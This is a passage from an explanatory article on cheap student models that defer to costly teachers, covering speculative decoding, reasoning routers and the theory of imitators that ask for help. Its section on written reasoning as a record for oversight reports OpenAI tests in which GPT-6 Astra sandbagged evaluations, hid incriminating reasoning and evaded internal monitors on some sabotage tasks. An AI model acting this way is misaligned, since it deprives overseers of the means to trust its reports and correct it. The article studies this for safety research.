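The output is "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 10% + 30% = 40% of the time, exactly as if the large model had written it alone. The same argument works for any number of tokens, because accepted drafts contribute min(L, S) to a token's probability and replacements contribute L − min(L, S), for a total of L.

This is a much stronger guarantee than CALM's. It holds at every position in every answer, so an average can't mask rare failures, and it needs no calibration set. It also holds for any small model, including one that drafts at random or was trained to sabotage the answer. A bad draft slows the system down but can't make any output more likely. The remaining caveats are rounding errors and programming mistakes. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) describes its independent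 version of the method as "provably lossless within numerics". Copying the large model's behaviour exactly also means reproducing its harmful answers.

### Why it saves more time than computation

The speed-up depends on how often the system accepts drafted tokens. If α is the average acceptance rate and γ the number of tokens in each draft, and acceptances are independent, one pass of the large model produces on average

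(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. In the "yes" and "no" example α is 0.7, so drafts of three tokens would yield about 2.5 tokens per pass. Leviathan and colleagues calculated the effect on speed and on total arithmetic, assuming that the small model costs nothing.

| Acceptance rate | Tokens per draft | Speed | Total arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.96 times | 1.53 times |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.53 times | 1.58 times |
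| 0.8 | 5 | 3.69 times | 1.63 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.86 times | 1.60 times |

In every row the system is faster but does more computation. In the third row, for example, the large model processes six positions in each pass and gets 3.69 usable tokens. The computation it does for rejected tokens is wasted.

The method still saves time because a chip generating one answer spends most of its time moving the model's weights from memory rather than calculating. The chip reads the weights only once to process six positions, so this takes about as long as processing one. Xia, Ribar and Balanca (2026) point out in *A Practical Investigation of Training-free Relaxed Speculative Decoding* that this advantage shrinks when the chip has less spare capacity, for example when it is serving many users at once.

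Leviathan and colleagues sped up an 11-billion-parameter T5 model by a factor of 2.6 to 3.4 on translation and 2.3 to 3.1 on summarization. The best drafting model had 77 million parameters. One with 800 million had more of its tokens accepted, but generated them so slowly that the speed-up fell to between 1.4 and 2.2. Drafting components built for a particular large model can do better. In one comparison on the 33-billion-parameter model Vicuna, *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) reports speed-ups of 1.79 for the original method and 2.81 for EAGLE, which uses such a component.

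Software can cancel much of the speedup from speculative decoding. Xia and colleagues timed a small Qwen3 model at 5.2 milliseconds per token when it ran alone and 16.5 when it drafted for a larger model inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The larger model took 19.5 milliseconds per token. At 16.5 milliseconds per drafted token, the system would be only about 1.15 times as fast as the larger model alone, even if the larger model accepted all five tokens in a draft. At 5.2 milliseconds, it would be 2.6 times as fast.

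### Checking an amplified teacher's answer

Speculative decoding depends on a language model being able to check a token much faster than it can write one. An amplified teacher can't check the student's answers this way, because it produces finished answers without probabilities. Estimating how likely the teacher was to give the student's answer would require running it, probably many times.

Designers can still use speculative decoding inside the teacher. Each call in the tree of subquestions is ordinary text generation, so a small model can draft it without changing the distribution of the teacher's answers. This keeps the whole transcript and every safety property of the procedure, but it doesn't reduce the number of calls. If the 781 calls in the earlier example run one after another, each 2.5 times as fast, they take as long as about 312 ordinary calls, which is still much slower than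 a single student answer.

Leviathan and colleagues also suggest that when one slow process needs the result of another, a fast model can guess the result so that both run in parallel. In an amplified teacher's tree of subquestions, the student could guess one answer, and the system could work on the next step while the full process checks the guess. If the guess is wrong, the system discards the later work. This again saves waiting time, but the number of calls stays the same or rises.

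To save computation as well, the system needs a check that costs less than an answer. Let *k* be the cost of checking, with the earlier symbols for the cost of a student answer (*s*), the cost of a teacher answer (*t*) and the share of queries that go to the teacher (*r*):

average cost = *s* + *k* + *r* × *t*

If the student uses 1 unit of compute per answer, the teacher 1,000 and the check 50, and the 10% of answers that fail the check go to the teacher, the average is 151 units, about 85% less than using the teacher alone. If checking an answer takes as much compute as having the teacher write one, the average is 1,101 units and the hybrid is worse than the teacher alone. Checks that use little compute exist only for some tasks, such as writing code that comes with tests or formal proofs that a program can verify. Even a reliable check doesn't reproduce speculative decoding's guarantee,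 because an answer can pass even if the teacher would have been very unlikely to give it.

### Accepting some departures for more speed

Exactness limits the speed-up because the average share of drafted tokens the system accepts can't exceed the overlap between the two models' probability distributions. Leviathan and colleagues proposed a lenient version that multiplies S(x) by a factor *l* below 1 before the comparison. On translation, the speed-up rose from 2.5× with the exact rule to 3.1× with *l* = 0.5 and 5× with *l* = 0.1.

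The lenient rule still guarantees that no token can be more than 1/*l* times as likely as under the large model, so rare tokens stay fairly rare. But this factor applies to every token, so the factors multiply over a sentence. With *l* = 0.5, a 20-token sentence could become up to 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. In the worst case, a harmful sentence that the large model would write once in a billion answers could appear about once in a thousand.

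**Speculative cascades** relax the rule differently. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding*, noted that the large model checks every draft anyway, so the system can compare both models' confidence before deciding which to follow. An ordinary cascade can't do this without calling the large model on every query. At each position, their basic rule follows the small model unless the large model is sufficiently more confident. Another version, the token rule, accepts a drafted token if the large model gives it at least a set fraction of the probability of its most likely token. If that fraction is one half and the most likely token has a probability of 40%, the system accepts any token that the large model gives at least 20%.

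The table shows how much faster each method was than a 3-billion-parameter T5 model at the same quality, with a 77-million-parameter model as the student.

| Method | Translation | One-sentence summaries | Longer summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade on whole answers | 2.46 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Lenient speculative decoding | 2.17 | 1.28 | 2.07 |
| Speculative cascade, comparing confidence | 2.61 | 1.34 | 2.21 |
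| Speculative cascade, token rule | 2.50 | 1.40 | 1.89 |

With newer Gemma models, the token rule often gave better answers than the large model alone. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) suggests that such gains may come from excluding unlikely tokens rather than from the cascade itself. The token rule never accepts a draft token to which the large model assigns a very low probability, and banning such tokens is enough to improve many models' answers. When the large model used the same ban without a cascade, it beat the speculative cascade by 0.38 percentage points on school mathematics and by 6.67 on AIME, a much harder competition. A test on easy questions would therefore have missed most of the loss.

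In the same paper, quality depended mainly on restraining the small model where it was overconfident. Blending the two models' probabilities solved between 50% and 66% of problems on a programming test. Adding a cap on tokens that the small model heavily overrates raised this to about 75%, close to the exact method, though the system accepted fewer tokens per step. Another approach trains a judge to decide which departures matter. Its results on the programming test depended on the training data, with a judge trained mostly on mathematics averaging 76.7% and one trained mostly on code averaging 57.9%.

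### When faster decoding takes longer

Accepting more tokens per pass saves time only if the length of the output doesn't grow by as much. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five relaxed acceptance rules on six benchmarks with 12 pairs of large models and drafters. At their loosest settings, the rules accepted an average of 1.34 times as many tokens per pass, but the outputs were 1.54 times as long. In 114 of the 360 combinations, the large model needed more passes than with exact speculative decoding. The extra length came mainly from longer written reasoning after the system had accepted tokens to which the large model assigned low probability.

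Accuracy fell by at least two points in 198 of the 300 combinations graded for accuracy. In the worst example, one rule cut passes on a coding benchmark by more than half, and accuracy fell from 58% to 2%. The token rule from speculative cascades lost only half a point on average while using 14% fewer passes. Part of that success may come from its ban on unlikely tokens, because the exact system in this comparison had no such ban.

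Xia and colleagues raise a practical objection to all relaxed rules. An operator who has tested the large model can add exact speculative decoding without retesting its abilities, because the output distribution is the same. A relaxed rule effectively creates a new model, and the extra speed may not justify testing a general-purpose system on everything people use it for. The same problem applies to safety tests, since a result showing that the large model refuses certain requests carries over to the exact version but not to a relaxed one.

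### Checking whole steps of reasoning

Exact speculative decoding checks drafts token by token, so it rejects many that express the same reasoning in different words. Several recent systems check whole steps instead. *ConfSpec* (2026) defines a step as text ending with a blank line. In SpecReason, a 2025 system described in *Beyond Tokens* (2026), the small model drafts a step and the large model rates it from 1 to 10. This kind of check can take little compute because the large model reads the step in one pass and writes only a score.

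It also replaces a mathematical rule with a model's judgment. *Beyond Tokens* criticises SpecReason for this, citing evidence that language models can be biased and unreliable judges. It is equally critical of Speculative Thinking, another 2025 system, which hands the reasoning to the large model when the small model writes words such as "wait" or "alternatively". A small model that is confidently wrong may never write them. The method in *Beyond Tokens* compares the drafted reasoning with the large model's internal states.

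SpecGuard, the system in *From Tokens to Steps* (2026), has the small model draft several versions of each step and selects the one most consistent with the others. It accepts that version only if the small model gave its tokens high probability and the tokens draw on the question or earlier accepted steps. Otherwise the large model recomputes the step. These checks should catch low-confidence or unsupported reasoning, but a confident misreading of the question could pass both.

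*Speculative Correction* (2026) has the large model revise drafts instead of accepting or rejecting them. It uses diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. On a set of mathematics problems, combining a small model's drafts with a large model's corrections scored 29.4% and was 2.17 times as fast as using the large model alone, which scored 30.0%. Given the uncertainty in these scores, the true loss in accuracy could be as large as 4.6 points. On easier school mathematics, the combination was clearly less accurate than the large model and closed only about a third of the gap between the small model and the large one. On a coding test, it was slower than the large model.

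## Quick answers or long reasoning in language models

Speculative decoding makes a language model write faster without changing how much it reasons. Many current models can also vary how much they reason, either answering at once or first writing out their working, which is sometimes thousands of tokens long. One network can therefore be the student when it answers at once and the amplified teacher when it reasons first, like AlphaGo Zero's network without and with its search. ChatGPT, which a billion people use every week according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), offers both kinds of answer.

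### Reasoning and voting as amplification

Written reasoning, known as chain of thought, is a form of amplification because it combines many passes through a network. A transformer makes one pass for each token it writes, so 5,000 tokens of reasoning add about 5,000 passes, and each pass can use what the earlier ones produced. Another form is repeated sampling, in which the system asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common final answer.

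No person directs the work when a language model answers quickly or reasons at length. In iterated amplification, a person chooses the subquestions, and each copy of the model receives only the one it has to answer. In a chain of thought, the model generates the steps itself, and each step can draw on everything written before it. A misleading claim near the start can therefore affect every later step, a problem that security amplification is meant to prevent.

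Developers often train reasoning by rewarding correct final answers, without anyone approving the individual steps. *AdaptThink* (2025), which trains models to decide when to reason, used only mathematics problems, partly because their answers provide accurate, verifiable rewards. Ought's objection to training on outcomes applies here because the reward favours any reasoning that leads to an accepted answer, whether or not a person would approve of it.

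Some products have moved closer to task splitting. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 16, 2026 describe a version of GPT-6 Pro in which several agents can work on different parts of a task in parallel. Users can open each finished part to see what the agent did, but the software presumably decides how to divide the task.

Voting favours the most common answer, which may not be the right one. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half of all questions and 40% of the time on the other half, and its wrong answers to any given question are all the same. A single answer is right 60% of the time. With very many votes, the model gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, so its accuracy falls to about 50%. Voting usually does better than this because wrong answers tend to vary.

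### Distilling reasoning into direct answers

If a model can find an answer by reasoning, developers may be able to train it to give that answer immediately. System 2 distillation, a 2024 method, attempts this. The name comes from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow and deliberate. The researchers used Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student. The model first answered a set of questions by a slow method. The researchers then discarded the intermediate text and trained the model to go straight from the question to the final answer.

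They assumed they had no correct answers to check against, so they filtered the training data by agreement. For questions with one short answer, they ran the slow method several times and kept the majority answer, or dropped the question if there was no majority. When the task was to judge which of two responses was better, they ran the method twice with the order swapped and kept the example only if the same response won both times. These filters remove inconsistent answers, but a mistake that the slow method makes every time stays in the training data.

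The researchers tested four slow methods:

- **Rephrase and Respond** restates the question in more detail and then answers it.
- **System 2 Attention** rewrites the question to remove opinions and irrelevant details before answering.
- **Branch-Solve-Merge** judges responses by listing criteria, scoring each criterion separately and combining the scores.
- **Chain of thought** writes out the steps of a mathematics problem.

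Distillation worked for every method except chain of thought. The table shows accuracy for the letter and coin tasks, which use Rephrase and Respond. For the judging tasks, which use Branch-Solve-Merge, it shows how often the model agreed with human experts on a benchmark separate from the training data.

| Task | Direct answer before training | Slow method | Direct answer after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
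| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Judging writing | 49.0% | 63.1% | 70.8% |
| Judging mathematics answers | 60.0% | 61.7% | 77.0% |
| Judging code | 62.2% | 70.6% | 74.3% |

Only part of the student's improvement to 98% on the letter task came from learning the slow method. When the researchers trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, accuracy rose from 30% to 69.5%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from practice on a simple task. The filter also helped, since training on unfiltered answers from the slow method gave 87.5%.

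The result for System 2 Attention is more relevant to safety. Language models often agree with an opinion stated in the question, even a wrong one, and this method rewrites the question to remove the opinion before the model answers. After distillation, the model resisted misleading opinions about as well as the full method did, without the rewriting step and with fewer tokens. A student can therefore keep some of the good behaviour that its teacher gets from an extra step. However, the test questions resembled the training questions, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of misleading prompt.

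Branch-Solve-Merge takes five to six times as much computation as an ordinary verdict from a language model. The judge distilled from it writes only four tokens, yet it agreed with the experts more often than Branch-Solve-Merge did in all eight categories of the benchmark. The researchers also trained a version that wrote an evaluation before its verdict, and in most categories it agreed with the experts less often than the verdict-only version.

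Chain of thought was the one method that did not distill well. The researchers collected 7,461 school mathematics questions and used the majority of ten reasoned answers to each as the training target. The distilled model did poorly, even when its final answer was chosen by a vote over several direct answers.

Only 56.8% of the training answers were correct, which is probably only part of the explanation. On the letter task, the student learned well from the slow method's unfiltered answers even though fewer than half were correct. The researchers say that mathematics needs a very different kind of reasoning. One plausible difference is that each step of a calculation depends on the previous result, and a direct answer leaves little room to work through the steps in order.

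Other researchers have removed the written steps gradually during training instead of all at once. By 2024 this had helped a lot but still did not match explicit reasoning. *Boost, Disentangle, and Customize* (2025) applies the same general approach to code generation, where slow methods include tree search and repeated revision.

A hybrid could use these results to choose by type of task, answering directly where distillation works and reasoning step by step in mathematics. It could also choose by question. The filter removes questions on which the reasoned answers disagree from the training set, so the student gets no practice on them, and the system should probably defer similar questions to the slow method. Running the slow method several times to identify them would take more compute than a single slow answer. Sampling several direct answers takes much less, and disagreement among a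 small model's answers worked well as a signal in Chen's cascade.

### Training a model to decide when to reason

Reinforcement learning can train the model to make this choice itself. In a simple version, the model receives

reward = 1 if the answer is right − *c* × tokens written

with 0 in place of the 1 for a wrong answer. It then earns more by reasoning if

P(right with reasoning) − P(right without) > *c* × extra tokens

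This is the deferral rule that Jitkrittum and colleagues derived, with a penalty for the extra text in place of the penalty for a teacher call. Suppose reasoning adds 4,500 tokens and *c* is 0.00002, so that 50,000 tokens count as much as one wrong answer. The penalty for reasoning is then 0.09. The model should answer directly if reasoning would raise its chance of a right answer from 97% to 98%, but it should reason if the chance would rise from 30% to 60%.

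To learn when to reason, a model has to try both reasoning and answering directly. A model that always reasons gets no evidence about which questions it could have answered directly. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) surveys several solutions. One method samples both reasoned and direct answers, then sets rewards by comparing answers between the two groups and within each group. Another adjusts the penalties during training to change which questions get reasoning.

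AutoThink, the method in *Learning When to Think* (2025), inserts an ellipsis that makes the model skip its reasoning some of the time. Several stages of training then stabilise the choice of whether to reason and shorten the text. After training, the model reasoned more often on harder problems. One model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote an average of 5,090 tokens when it reasoned, and 56.4% of those answers were right. The paper attributes the slightly lower accuracy of reasoned answers to the harder problems they deal with.

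*AdaptThink* reports better performance with much less computation. On relatively simple tasks, its models performed better without long reasoning. However, the experiments used only models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The training covered only mathematics, although the trained models also did well on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

Average accuracy can hide the mistakes a model makes by answering hard questions without reasoning. If skipping the reasoning prevents 20 mistakes on easy questions and causes 10 on hard ones, overall accuracy rises, but the 10 new mistakes may matter more. In a hybrid, they go undetected because when the fast model skips the reasoning, it also doesn't defer to the teacher. By running every test question with and without reasoning, a developer can count both the mistakes prevented and the mistakes caused. In deployment, this would require auditing a random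 sample of the direct answers.

*When to Continue Thinking* (2025) found that models could recover some reasoning steps even when the prompt suppressed explicit reasoning. Its training method uses this behaviour by encouraging direct answers to simple questions, letting the model recover its reasoning on others, and regulating how much extra text this adds.

### GPT-5's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it automated the choice between quick answers and long reasoning for ChatGPT users. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them in real time. The router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". In the system card, OpenAI said it continued to train the router on when users switched models,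 which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of the two models answered instead.

These training signals reveal some errors better than others. A user who gets a poor quick answer may switch to the reasoning model, which is evidence that the router should have chosen it. But users have no reason to switch if they don't notice a mistake, and they may prefer the wrong answer because it arrived sooner. Measured correctness could expose that error, but outsiders can't tell how much weight OpenAI gave it. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's architecture and the training methods and data among the details that OpenAI did not disclose.

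William Falcon, head of the AI company Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that developers had been combining models since about 2018, and that GPT-4 might have used a router without outsiders knowing.

At launch, paying users could already select the reasoning model themselves. Five days later, OpenAI added a choice of "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and restored GPT-4o as a standard option for paying users. In September, after complaints about slow answers, it let Plus, Business and Pro subscribers set how long the reasoning model should think. GPT-5.1, released in November, made the two models more alike. Its fast model did some light reasoning on harder questions, and its reasoning model adjusted its thinking time more precisely. "Auto" still routed queries between them.

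On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its low-cost plan. These users then got the fast model by default and had to select reasoning from a menu. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reported, following WIRED, that the change affected hundreds of millions of people.

OpenAI said it rolled back the router for free users to maximise choice. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) gives a different reason. The router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months but reduced daily active users, because people preferred speed to quality. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the change as a way to save money. These explanations are compatible, since quick answers are both cheaper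 and more popular, but none of them concerns how often the router chose the wrong model.

Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. In March 2026 it became an optional setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). From June, the setting controlled whether a query could move from "Instant" to "Medium" reasoning. In August, OpenAI began using one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for both quick and reasoned answers on its Plus and Pro plans, with a slider to set how much the model reasoned. Free users got a "Think" button for harder questions. A year earlier, OpenAI had announced in the GPT-5 system card that it planned to merge the two models.

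By the end of October 2026, most ChatGPT users chose the amount of reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists five levels: Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. GPT-6 Sol handles the first four and GPT-6 Astra handles Pro. The higher levels require more expensive plans. Business accounts still have a setting that lets ChatGPT add reasoning automatically when a user selects Instant, but Plus and Pro subscribers don't have it on the web. Developers using OpenAI's models set the level in their code. For GPT-5, OpenAI added a "minimal" setting that gives faster answers without extensive reasoning first.

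Usage limits can also change which model answers. When subscribers to the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT switches them to GPT-5.6 with Medium reasoning. This reduces the reasoning effort even if the next question is hard.

Users who choose between a quick answer and long reasoning have the advantage of knowing how much depends on the answer. But they often can't tell when a quick answer is likely to be wrong, especially in a subject they don't know well. Their patience also affects the deferral rate.

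### Written reasoning as a record for oversight

Long reasoning gives a person or another model much more text to search for signs of deception or sabotage than a quick answer does. OpenAI developed 13 tests of how well such monitoring works. According to a summary by Winsome Marketing, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions, and longer reasoning generally made a model easier to monitor.

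In the opening example, nearly all the expected harm comes from the student's answers. If only the answers to deferred queries come with written reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning and catches every harmful answer to those queries would lower the expected number of harmful answers per million queries from 9.01 to 9.00. To lower it further, the monitor would have to recognise harm in the student's quick answers, which have no written reasoning.

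Training a model to choose when to reason could further shrink the written record of its reasoning. If the reward counts right answers and penalizes tokens, the model learns to leave out reasoning that doesn't improve accuracy, even if the text would have helped a monitor. A developer could reduce the penalty or require some written reasoning before any risky action, but the model would then use more tokens.

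Users may see even less of the reasoning than the operator does. According to OpenAI's 2026 help page for GPT-5.5, ChatGPT might show no trace of brief reasoning when Instant passed a request to the reasoning model. GPT-6, introduced in October 2026, can start its answer while it is still thinking, so a user could act on the first part before a monitor has seen all the reasoning.

A written record of a model's reasoning is useful only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. System 2 distillation gives one reason to doubt that it does, because the distilled model solved the coin problems almost as well as its teacher without writing any steps. A network can evidently do some of this reasoning internally, so a model that writes out its steps could still omit part of what determined the answer.

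OpenAI found a related weakness in GPT-6 Astra. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and on some sabotage tasks it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. The system card, as quoted by The Stack, says Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's "across most output token lengths", so the decline is not just a result of Astra writing less.

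OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging, but if the flags depend partly on reading the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less of its reasoning could be flagged less often without behaving better.

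OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is reassuring for long, difficult tasks, where a model probably needs to write down its working, but less so for a hybrid, which is designed to give quick answers to tasks that need little reasoning.

Researchers had warned that this form of oversight might not last. A 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called it valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. One threat is a design that lets a model reason for longer without writing more. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly.

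The experts who spoke to Fortune worried more about the precedent than about Astra's own reasoning. If other companies adopted the technique and took it further, models might eventually reason in ways that people couldn't read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning monitorable.

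OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. For now, it monitors all external uses of Astra that involve tools, which it says takes significant compute. In a hybrid whose teacher uses a lot of compute, the extra amount could be relatively small. If monitoring each query in the opening example took as much compute as five student answers, the average per query would rise from 101 units to 106, still about 89% less than using the teacher alone. The harder problem is that the monitor would have only a quick answer to read for nine queries in ten.

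## What has been proved about imitators that ask for help

The deferral rules described so far are supported by measurements or calibrated guarantees of average performance. For some simple settings, learning theorists have proved stronger results that limit the chance of a rare disaster. These results concern an imitator, a program that learns to act as its teacher would and can ask the teacher what to do at any step. In a hybrid, the student is the imitator, and it defers by asking the teacher.

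### Consulting a person at random

Christiano proposed an early version of this idea, which he called a human in the counterfactual loop, for systems that make decisions too quickly or too often for a person to review, such as programs that trade assets. Whenever the system needs a person's judgment, it predicts what the person would say and acts on that prediction. With a small probability, 0.001% in his example, it also consults the person, who can take a long time to respond. These rare responses train the predictor. Because the predictor can't foresee which decisions a person will check, it can't be accurate only on those.

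A system that consults the person on 0.001% of its decisions will ask about ten in a million. Christiano mainly worried that the system could keep making bad predictions in situations the person almost never sees. However common such a situation is, the system will handle about 100,000 instances of it, on average, for each one the person checks. He also worried that a few bad predictions could cause a catastrophe before anyone corrected them.

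The hardest case is a predictor that hasn't ruled out either of two hypotheses, a correct one and one that differs from it only in a few strategically chosen situations. Random checks will probably miss those situations, but a single check in any of them would show which hypothesis is correct. Christiano therefore asked whether the system could use its own predictions to find the questions most worth asking.

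### Asking when good predictors disagree

Jessica Taylor's *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* considers a simplified version of the problem, in which a system has *n* predictors of a person's answers. One is good and the rest may be arbitrarily bad, even malicious, but nobody knows which one is good. If the system searched for questions on which the predictors disagree and put those to the person, a malicious predictor could deliberately disagree about a strange question that is harmful to ask.

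Taylor's scheme considers only questions that arise in normal use. If predictors with good records disagree about a question, the system asks the person, uses the answer and scores each predictor against it. If they agree, it uses their shared answer. A malicious predictor can still wait for a suitable question, but questions that arise in normal use are unlikely to be harmful to ask.

In the simplest case, every predictor gives one definite answer, and the good predictor always matches the person. When the predictors disagree, the system asks the person and drops the predictors that were wrong. Each question removes at least one predictor, so a system that starts with 1,000 asks at most 999 questions, however long it runs. It never gives a wrong answer, because it answers on its own only when all the remaining predictors, including the good one, agree.

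People are less consistent than that, so one mismatch is only weak evidence against a predictor. Taylor hoped to prove a similar limit for a scoring system, with the number of questions growing not much faster than *n*. Another problem is that the predictors may disagree when the system can't wait for a person. Taylor's partial solution is to look ahead for likely disagreements, using a search too weak for a malicious predictor to exploit.

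### An imitator that underestimates every action

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proved limits of this kind for a teacher who acts partly at random. Its results don't require the environment to restart, whereas earlier theory assumed restarts, like a driving program getting a new car after every crash.

The imitator begins with a list of models of the teacher. Each model gives the probability of every action in every situation, and each has a starting weight. When the teacher acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted the action well gain weight. It learns nothing about the teacher from its own actions. At each step it then does the following:

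1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps those that are still plausible. A model is plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any plausible model gives.
3. It chooses an action with these probabilities. Where the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, θ, it asks the teacher to act.

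Suppose three models are plausible and there are three possible actions.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Model 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Model 3 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Imitator acting alone | 50% | 20% | 10% | 80% |

The imitator asks the teacher the other 20% of the time. If Model 1 is true, action C happens 10% of the time through the imitator and another 2% through the teacher, for a total of 12%. In general, as long as the true model stays plausible, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the teacher in control, so an action the teacher would never take has zero probability.

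If each model assigns all its probability to a different action, every minimum is zero and the imitator always asks for help. This is Taylor's rule adapted to uncertain predictions.

### What the theorems say about queries and disasters

Let *w* be the starting weight of the true model and |A| the number of possible actions. Theorem 1 limits how often the imitator asks:

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ S, where S = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/*w* + 12)

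Because the sum is finite even over an infinite run, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, but the number of questions can still grow without limit. For example, if θ were 1/√*t* at step *t*, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

Theorem 2 concerns the condition on which the safety of the rule depends:

P(the true model is plausible at every step) ≥ 1 − α/*w*

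With a smaller α, the imitator is safer because it considers more models, but it also asks for help more often. Dividing α by 10 multiplies S by 1,000.

Theorem 5 limits the probability of a bad event. Let *p* be the probability that the event happens within *t* steps if the teacher makes every decision. With the imitator in charge, the probability that it happens while the true model stays plausible throughout is at most

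*t*²S / (ln *x* − 3 ln ln(1 + *x*^(1/3)))³, where *x* = *t*²S / (27*p*)

The α/*w* term covers the case where the true model drops out. The bound falls towards zero as *p* does, but very slowly, because *p* appears only inside a logarithm. The theorem doesn't require a limit on how bad an event can be, which makes it suitable for catastrophes. It assumes fairness, meaning that the environment and the teacher respond to an action the same way whoever chose it.

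### A travel agency with half a million models

Cohen and colleagues illustrated the imitator with an invented travel agency. An employee with three clients decides on four yes-or-no requirements for each restaurant booking, such as whether the restaurant must have a Michelin star. For each client and requirement, the employee says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives twelve unknown probabilities and 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the employee. A client leaves if the recommendations fit some other set of tastes more than 100 times better than the client's own.

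With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the employee for help an average of 487 times per run over 20 runs, and no client left. A client needs a recommendation in only about 12,300 of a run's 32,768 steps, so the imitator asked at about 4% of the steps where it had a real decision to make. The safety result is encouraging, but the runs included only 60 clients in total, so the true loss rate could still be as high as about 5% per client.

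The theorem promises far less than the experiment delivered. There are 17 possible actions: the 16 combinations of requirements, and doing nothing. If all the models start with equal weight, then

S = 17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁵⁰

By a standard inequality, Theorem 1 implies that the expected number of questions in *t* steps is at most S^(1/3) × *t*^(2/3). For the travel agency, this limit is about 6 × 10¹⁹ questions in a run of 32,768 steps. It falls below one question per step only after 2.2 × 10⁵⁰ steps, which would take about 7 × 10³³ years at a billion steps per second. Theorem 5 uses the same constant and is just as loose. Its limit falls below 100% here only if the event's probability under the employee is less than one in 10 to the power of 2.7 × 10¹⁹.

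Theorem 2 gives a much tighter bound. The chance that the true model ever drops out is at most α/*w*, or about one in 190 million. If a client always wants a restaurant with a Michelin star, the employee never recommends one without it, so the chance that the imitator ever does so by its own choice is also at most α/*w*. The method therefore gives a strong guarantee against actions the teacher would never take, but at this scale it guarantees almost nothing about actions the teacher takes rarely.

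Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α and *w* disappointing and don't know whether a better proof could remove it. They suggest having the teacher make all the decisions at first, so that the true model gains weight before the imitator takes over. This helps a great deal, but if the true model reached a weight of 50% and the operator set α to 0.001, S would still be about 10¹², and the limit on questions would be uninformative for the first trillion steps.

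### When the true teacher is not among the models

All these theorems assume that one of the models matches the teacher exactly. Cohen and colleagues admit this is often unrealistic, because any computer model of a person will differ from the person somewhere. They think it plausible that the imitator would still be safe if the closest model rarely caused bad events, but they leave approximate matches to later research. The operator also has to set α well below *w*, the starting weight of the matching model, and must estimate *w* without knowing which model that is.

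An amplified teacher made entirely of software meets the assumption more easily than a person does, because it is a program and the list of models can contain every program that runs fast enough. Cohen and colleagues suggest halving a model's starting weight for each extra bit of program length. But if the program includes a network whose parameters fill ten billion bits, its starting weight is at most about 2 to the power of −10¹⁰, and α has to be smaller still.

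Computation is a more basic obstacle. To compare the plausible models, the imitator has to run them, and one of them is an exact copy of the teacher. If the teacher needs a thousand model calls to answer a question, the copy presumably needs about as many, unless a program that needs less computation behaves identically. The imitator would then save no computation by not asking. The method is better suited to a teacher who is expensive for reasons other than computation, such as a person whose time costs more than the computer's.

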